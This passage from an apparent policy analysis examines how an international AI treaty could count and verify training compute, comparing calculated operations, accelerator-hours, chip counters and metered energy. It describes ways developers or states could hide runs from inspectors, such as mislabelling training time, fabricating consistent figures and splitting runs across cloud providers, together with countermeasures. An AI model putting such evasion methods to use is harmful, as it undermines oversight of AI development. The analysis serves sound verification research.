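- Does it create inputs specific to the model, which depend on the model's current state?

AlphaGo Zero's search meets the second condition because its practice games reflected how well the network played at the time. But if a developer saved the games and trained a different network on them, the answer to both questions would be no. The second network's total would include only about 10^11 operations per move, although producing its training data took just as much compute as before.

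Under the European Commission's guidelines, a language model trained in a similar way could have two different compute totals. The total for the 10^25 threshold includes all compute that contributes to the model's abilities, so the search would count. For the 10^23 threshold, only compute "directly contributing to parameter updates" counts, which might exclude the search.

Tülu 405B is a case where the scope rule hardly affects the total. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit research organisation, made it by giving Llama 3.1 405B further training. One stage was preference tuning, which taught the model to favour more useful answers:

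1. Several models, including Tülu, answered a set of prompts.
2. Another model scored the answers, and the developers used the scores to form pairs of better and worse ones.
3. A frozen copy of Tülu calculated how likely it was to give each answer.
4. The version in training made the same calculation, and the developers adjusted it to favour the better answers.

Erben and colleagues would count steps 3 and 4 but leave out steps 1 and 2, because other developers could reuse the answers and scores. For a model with N parameters, the frozen copy performs 2N operations per token and the model in training performs 6N. With 405 billion parameters and about 150 million tokens, the total is 5 × 10^20 operations.

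The original model took about 4 × 10^25 operations to train, so preference tuning added roughly 0.001%. Writing and scoring the answers would have added only about 1% even if it had taken a thousand times as many operations as the tuning. The tuning still improved Tülu's average test score from 58.2 to 61.2, and Erben and colleagues warn that techniques that use so little compute can strengthen particular abilities that matter for safety.

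Tülu's total depends on whether it includes the training of the model it started from. The Allen Institute would declare 5 × 10^20 operations if it counted only its own preference tuning. If it also had to count Llama's training, the figure would be about 80,000 times larger, and nearly all of it would depend on what Meta reported.

### Where a run begins and ends

Developers used to train a model once, give it comparatively little post-training and release it. A treaty could fairly easily treat that sequence as one run. Defining a run is harder if developers keep training a model after its release, because there is no obvious point at which to add up the total.

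Suppose a developer adds 5 × 10^22 operations of training to the same model every month. If each month counts as a separate run, each run uses only a twentieth of MIRI's limit, but if the months are added together, the model reaches the limit after 20 months.

The European Commission counts all of a company's development of a model toward one total, starting with the main pre-training run and continuing after release. Its draft would have treated a company's own modification as a new model if the modification used more than about a third of the compute that set the relevant threshold. Carrying the total over seems better for a ban, since otherwise a developer could enlarge a model indefinitely through small updates.

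Erben and colleagues suggest that a developer that trains continuously should notify the regulator once it commits to a schedule that will cross the threshold within a set period. An international inspectorate could similarly approve a monthly amount of training and keep a running total for each model.

Reinforcement learning also blurs the boundary, because the model generates its own training material. Reinforcement learning used to be a minor part of most language models' training. Epoch AI thinks turning GPT-4o into the reasoning model o1 probably took less than 10% as much compute as pre-training GPT-4o, although OpenAI has published neither amount. Scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, rose from 48% for GPT-4o to 77% for o1, partly because o1 also used more compute to answer each question.

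In 2025, Epoch AI estimated that compute for reinforcement learning was growing tenfold every three to five months, compared with four- to fivefold a year for pre-training. That pace couldn't last once reinforcement learning took up most of a developer's training budget, but a few more months of it would have made the compute used to generate answers during training a large part of the total.

Generating an answer for training involves the same kind of computation as generating one for a customer. A company might also train on some of its past conversations with customers, in which case whether the original computation was training depends on what the company later did with the text. AI models can also produce training exercises. Epoch AI reports that the developers of Kimi K2 used models to create whole practice environments, including tools, tasks and marking schemes. A treaty would have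 to specify which of these steps count as training.

Missing stages most affect operation counts calculated from the model and its data. A developer has to list every stage and know how many tokens the model generated, including those in rejected answers. If it omits a stage, the calculation does not reveal the omission.

An operator can total accelerator-hours or energy for a whole site without defining a training run, but someone still has to determine which part was training. Hours are easier to divide because operators usually record which job each chip is assigned to, while an electricity meter gives one figure for all the jobs it covers. Chip counters also include the work of generating outputs in their totals, and connecting that work to a particular model requires something like flexHEG's logs.

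At 40% utilisation, a site with 10,000 H100s performs about 10^25 operations a month. If the operator recorded a tenth of the month's hours as customer service when the chips were training a model, its declared training total would omit about 10^24 operations, as much as MIRI's treaty allows for an entire run. The site's reported total hours and electricity use would still be correct.

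## What inspectors can check, and with how much error

Inspectors could confirm such a site's total hours by counting its chips, but they would need other evidence to tell how much of that time went to training. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker and colleagues distinguish three things inspectors have to check: that the declared work happened as described, that the same chips did no other large job, and that nobody is keeping chips elsewhere. A cheat has to get past only one of these checks and will pick the weakest. Measuring declared runs to within 5% therefore achieves little if a tenth of the site's time remains unexplained.

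### What each unit requires inspectors to see

| Unit | What inspectors have to see | What the state reveals | Error that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculated operations | Training code, data and architecture | Nearly everything about the model | A few per cent for the stages the developer lists; no bound on stages it omits |
| Accelerator-hours | Chips, serial numbers, seals and job logs | The size of the site and which jobs it ran | Almost none for the site's total; threefold after conversion to operations if utilisation is unknown |
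| Chip counters | Signed records from every chip | How busy the chips were | About 5% in controlled tests; unknown if somebody tampers |
| Metered energy | Sealed meters | The site's power use | About fivefold after conversion to operations |

Checking calculated operations requires the most access, and Article IV of the draft treaty from Scher and colleagues is extremely intrusive. The treaty's technical staff would read all the developer's training code and data under supervision, with a log of what they viewed and safeguards against copying. They could not take data or storage devices off site. They could refuse the run if the developer withheld too much, and could demand copies of the model saved during training, including the final one.

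A data set of 2.4 trillion tokens takes up roughly 10 terabytes as text, and an inspector with access to it can easily count the tokens by running the developer's own software over it. But the files don't show whether the developer trained on this data, how many times, or whether it also used other data.

To check accelerator-hours, inspectors need access to the building but not to the model. Article V of the draft gives each state 120 days to register every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents, including the chips' serial numbers where available. The state then has to update the register at least every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving chips. A broken chip counts as a working one until the technical body certifies its destruction.

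Inspectors could check a random sample of serial numbers instead of all of them. Suppose a site declares 10,000 H100s but has secretly moved 325 elsewhere, enough to perform 10^24 operations in 90 days at 40% utilisation. Inspectors who looked for 70 randomly chosen chips would have a 90% chance of finding at least one missing. If the owner had moved only 16, they would have to look for about 1,340 to have the same chance. Seals and cameras can cover the time between visits, and the International Atomic Energy Agency already uses more than 23,000 seals and 1,400 cameras at nuclear sites. Job logs are weaker evidence because the operator writes them.

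Inspectors could check a signed counter record in seconds, and a daily total would reveal little about the model, but they may not be able to trust the signature. Baker and colleagues cite a count of 55 vulnerabilities that researchers found in Intel's and AMD's security features in 2024. Engineers usually can't repair a flaw in the circuits after manufacture, and replacing four million H100s would cost about $120 billion.

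Meters reveal the least, but more accurate metering is more intrusive. Baker and colleagues think keeping errors small might require a sensor on every chip, which would mean making and installing millions of them. One sensor per rack would be cheaper but less precise.

### Comparing two estimates of the same run

In a concordance check, a regulator compares independent estimates of the compute used in one training run, such as the calculated total and the hardware-based estimate. Erben and colleagues would treat a gap of more than tenfold as implausible, and so as evidence that the developer had broken the rules. They set the threshold this high partly because honest estimates can differ by up to a factor of two. They would also let the regulator ask for a more detailed justification.

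The 30% margin in the European Commission's guidelines applies to a single estimate and doesn't require anyone to compare two figures. An inspectorate could still use 30% as the tolerance for such a comparison.

Suppose a developer declares a calculated total of 10^24 operations, exactly MIRI's limit, and inspectors make their own hardware-based estimate. The table shows the largest run that could pass this check.

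| Largest gap inspectors accept | If their estimate is accurate | If their estimate is half the true total |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.3 × 10^24 | 2.6 × 10^24 |
| Twofold | 2 × 10^24 | 4 × 10^24 |
| Tenfold | 10^25 | 2 × 10^25 |

A tenfold tolerance is therefore useless for a ban at this level unless inspectors also pursue smaller gaps. The 30% tolerance is much better, but it would produce many false alarms. The two methods typically differed by a factor of about 1.4 in the comparison of 23 models described earlier. If that is the usual gap, inspectors would question roughly half of all honest developers. The gap should shrink when developers supply measured utilisation, so that outsiders don't have to guess it.

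The Commission sets the margin at 30% of the reported estimate, so a report of 10^24 operations could stand for a run of up to 1.3 × 10^24. If the margin were 30% of the true total, the run could be as large as 1.43 × 10^24.

A treaty could compensate for a loose tolerance by allowing only smaller runs. It would have to prohibit any declared total above 5 × 10^23 with a twofold tolerance, or above 10^23 with a tenfold tolerance. Honest developers would lose half of their allowance in the first case and nine-tenths in the second.

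#### When the developer makes its figures agree

Erben and colleagues concede that comparing a developer's figures with one another can't detect fraud. For example, a developer might train a model with 70 billion parameters on 4.6 trillion tokens, which takes 1.9 × 10^24 operations. At 40% utilisation on H100s, the run lasts 1.36 million accelerator-hours. The developer reports the hours truthfully but halves the token count to 2.3 trillion and claims 20% utilisation. The estimate from parameters and tokens and the estimate from hours and utilisation are then both 9.7 × 10^23 operations, although the run was nearly twice the legal limit.

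Inspectors could expose this by timing a short stretch of the declared training on the developer's own chips. If the chips reached 40% utilisation in the test, 1.36 million hours should have produced twice as many operations as the developer reported. Baker and colleagues list work that seems unnecessarily slow as a sign of hidden computing. But the developer could deliberately slow the test, and working out how fast a given job should run on a given cluster is still an open research problem.

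### Records from cloud companies

When a developer rents its chips, the cloud company has figures that don't come from the developer. Erben and colleagues suggest using them to judge the type and size of the work. A customer that rents tens of thousands of accelerators on a fast network for months is probably training a large model. Multiplying the chips' combined peak rate by the rental time and an assumed utilisation gives an upper bound on the operations in the run. Data on traffic between the chips can narrow the estimate.

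A developer could get around this by splitting a run between cloud companies. If three companies each supplied a third of a run of 1.5 × 10^24 operations, each would record only half the operations MIRI's limit allows, so inspectors would have to combine each customer's records from all the companies. The records are less independent when the developer and the cloud company belong to the same group.

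Erben and colleagues also worry about legal reach, because around 75% of data centres are outside Europe. They suggest that developers could volunteer cloud records as proof of compliance. A treaty could solve the problem of reach by having each state require these records under its own law. But a government that wanted to hide a run could order its cloud companies to falsify them, so the records, though good evidence against a company, are much weaker evidence against a state.

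### Re-running samples of the declared work

The most direct way to check a declared run is to repeat parts of it:

1. During training, the developer saves a copy of the model at regular intervals and records the data used in between.
2. Inspectors pick some of the intervals at random.
3. They load the copy from the start of each interval, train it on the recorded data, and compare the result with the copy from the end.

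The match is only approximate, because chips can add the same numbers in a different order and round them differently.

Re-running would make it much harder to lie about the token count. The developer in the earlier example would need a record showing that 2.3 trillion tokens produced a model that took 4.6 trillion, so at some point in the record the model would have to change by more than the listed data could explain. The developer could try to hide the extra training before the first saved copy, so inspectors would also have to check that the run began from random numbers.

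The amount of computation inspectors must repeat depends on how much of the record might be false. Suppose a run of 10^24 operations is divided into 1,000 equal intervals. If the developer faked 100 of them, re-running 22 chosen at random would give inspectors a 90% chance of picking at least one fake. That takes 2.2 × 10^22 operations, or about six days on 100 H100s at 40% utilisation. If the developer faked only ten, inspectors would have to re-run about 205, which would take two months on the same chips. Shorter intervals would reduce the computation per test but require more storage, because each interval needs a saved copy of the model. A model with 70 billion parameters takes up 140 gigabytes in 16-bit format, so 1,000 copies fill 140 terabytes and 10,000 copies fill 1.4 petabytes.

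These odds hold only if a re-run always exposes a fake. Baker and colleagues warn that a developer might construct results that pass the test without doing the work, and that inspectors would need further tests to catch this.

Inspectors also need somewhere to do the re-running. Baker and colleagues propose "trusted clusters", in which the inspecting side supplies and guards the computers while the inspected side controls what leaves the building. Scher and Thiergart think such shared infrastructure would be hard to achieve. A trusted cluster would work best with the same type of chip that the developer used, but one side may suspect that the other's chips contain hidden functions. Simulating those chips on trusted hardware would take about 10,000 times as much computing, according to one expert interviewed by Baker and colleagues. Baker and colleagues suggest having the developer convert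 its code to run on the inspectors' chips instead.

#### Checking work other than training

Inspectors who only re-run declared training runs will miss training that an operator has recorded as answering customer requests. To catch it, they also need to sample the records of those requests and check that the named model produces the recorded answers.

The operator must not be able to rewrite records after learning which ones inspectors want. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes putting a network tap on every data cable between a cluster and the outside world. The tap computes a hash of all the data that passes through. An auditor can later pick a hash and demand the original data, which must match that hash.

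*A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* combines taps with random sampling in a similar way. The inspectors' software would examine the samples on computers with no outside connection, so inspectors would not need to take the data away. The design is meant to identify every forward pass, which would help separate training from inference.

Taps at the edge of a cluster don't capture traffic between the chips inside it. Baker and colleagues say that tapping all communication between chips would require redesigned networking hardware, some of which manufacturers build into the same package as the chip. Taps are also useful only if the traffic is unencrypted or the operator shares the key.

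### Recognising training from network traffic

Inspectors may be able to tell training from inference without reading the data sent between chips, because training sends far more. When separate groups of chips train one model together, they have to exchange updates to its parameters. For a model with 70 billion parameters, a full set of 16-bit updates is 140 gigabytes. By comparison, chips generating 100,000 tokens a second send out less than a megabyte of text per second.

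Scher and Thiergart would use this difference to prevent training instead of just detecting it. In their example, fast links connect 128 chips to one another, but only a slow link connects the group to anything else. If the slow link carried 100 megabits per second, a full set of updates would take about three hours to cross it. A run with 150,000 such exchanges would take more than 50 years. They think this would need only small changes to existing equipment and wouldn't require inspectors to see any code.

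The bandwidth cap works much better for a high limit than for a low one. At 40% utilisation, a group of 128 H100s could reach 10^24 operations alone in seven and a half months, but would need 63 years to reach 10^26. Better methods for training over slow connections would also weaken the cap. With the hundredfold reduction in bandwidth that Google DeepMind reported, the 150,000 exchanges would take about six months.

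Simply classifying the traffic is less intrusive but easier to fool. Scher and Thiergart expect classification based on outside measurements to be difficult when a state tries to evade it, although temporary access to the code would help by giving inspectors correctly labelled examples. Baker and colleagues would use classification only as a supplement, because it can't show whether the training on a chip was legal.

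Inspectors could also test the chips themselves. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) explores giving GPUs specially designed computations and using their timing and memory behaviour as signs of how busy the GPUs are. The method is meant for cases where inspectors trust neither the chip nor its host machine. It might help confirm that a supposedly idle chip was idle, but it would not show what a busy chip was computing.

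### How much work could stay mislabelled

Dean and Larsen estimate that stronger auditing could hold the error in a company's accounts to about 6%. This figure is their forecast of how much computing would end up in the wrong category, and it does not apply to the size of a training run.

An error of 6% might be tolerable for a cap on capabilities research. If the error is 6% of all the company's computing, a company that reported using 15% for such research might actually be using 21%. The same error would be far too large for a ban on individual runs. For a company with a million H100s, 6% is 526 million accelerator-hours a year, enough for about 750 runs of 10^24 operations at 40% utilisation.

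Baker and colleagues also aim to detect violations above the limit in MIRI's treaty, in which thousands of chips run for several months. Even 2,000 H100s running for two months would perform about 4 × 10^24 operations, four times that limit. Baker and colleagues think devices outside the chip are suited to agreements that can tolerate a small fraction of computing going undeclared. That fraction becomes more dangerous as algorithms improve and total computing grows.

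### How ready the methods are

Inspectors could start counting chips, fitting seals and reading meters soon, but most of the more precise methods don't exist yet in a form that could withstand a determined state. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart judged that the vast majority of the methods they reviewed needed years of research, but that physical access could often substitute for missing technology. In 2025, Baker and colleagues described a plausible answer to every problem they found, but expected that cheats could get around the technical methods until engineers made substantial progress.

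Designs have become more detailed in 2026, and the field is growing from a small base. About 40 people attended a workshop on verifying AI treaties that Cankaya's *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* describes as the first of its kind. More than 100 attended a broader meeting on evidence about AI systems in May 2026, according to *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026).

Amodo Design is building verification tools, but its *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* says it still needs companies and governments to choose the most important claims to verify. Its examples include showing that chips only run finished models, or that training follows agreed code and data. None of the examples is a total number of operations, although a verified record of the code and data would provide one.

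Interviews and whistleblower programmes need much less preparation. Baker and colleagues count 529 named contributors to Llama 3 and 287 to GPT-4, so hiding such a run could require many people to keep quiet. But a state might use a small, closely watched team, and the number of people needed will fall as AI takes over more of the work. A witness is also more likely to know that a secret run took place than whether it used 9 × 10^23 operations or 1.1 × 10^24.

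### What a rival state might accept

The AI Act gives companies in Europe some protection when they hand over technical secrets, because it requires the European Commission to keep them confidential. A similar legal promise would mean much less to a Chinese laboratory facing American inspectors, or to an American laboratory facing Chinese inspectors.

States would probably accept chip counts and monthly energy totals most easily. Baker and colleagues argue that a list of data centres is much less useful to a rival than a model or its training methods. They add that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. A 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles is a precedent for measuring from outside, since it let inspectors weigh and scan vehicles leaving certain factories without entering the buildings. Scher and colleagues think similar monitoring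 of a data centre would provide some clues, but not enough to rule out banned training.

Job logs and utilisation figures are more sensitive, since they show what a laboratory is working on and how good its engineers are. Military and intelligence sites might refuse to share even these. Article VII of the draft would allow more automated checks and fewer foreign visitors at sensitive sites. The drafters concede that different rules for different sites could look unfair. Such rules could also help a cheat choose where to put a secret run.

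Access to code and data is the hardest to accept. The draft lets the technical body demand the finished model, and a 140-gigabyte model fits on a pocket-sized drive. The training data might include medical records, bank details or classified documents. The technical body would also share information about declared runs with the American and Chinese governments.

Article IV may be less burdensome than it sounds. Runs above 10^22 operations could use only techniques from an approved list, so their code should contain fewer secrets than a leading company's code does today. The data would still be sensitive, but a state could avoid showing it by keeping its runs below 10^22 operations.

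Several technologies could let inspectors run a test on secret material and learn only whether it passed. The UK's AI Security Institute has tried one of them, confidential computing, in a pilot with Anthropic, but used it to evaluate a model, not to check how much computing went into it. Baker and colleagues think attackers could probably break current versions of confidential computing. Another option is a zero-knowledge proof, which shows mathematically, without revealing the data, that a computation was carried out correctly. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* treats these proofs only as a tentative backup, for use if they mature.

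Trusted clusters could do the same job with more ordinary equipment. The inspected state would still worry that the inspectors' devices contained spying equipment, and the inspectors would worry about tampering. Baker and colleagues suggest open designs and random inspections, much as they do for chip counters. Cankaya and colleagues try to avoid needing a processor that both sides trust. Until one of these arrangements works, developers who want to train above 10^22 operations under the draft treaty will have to let foreign inspectors read their data.
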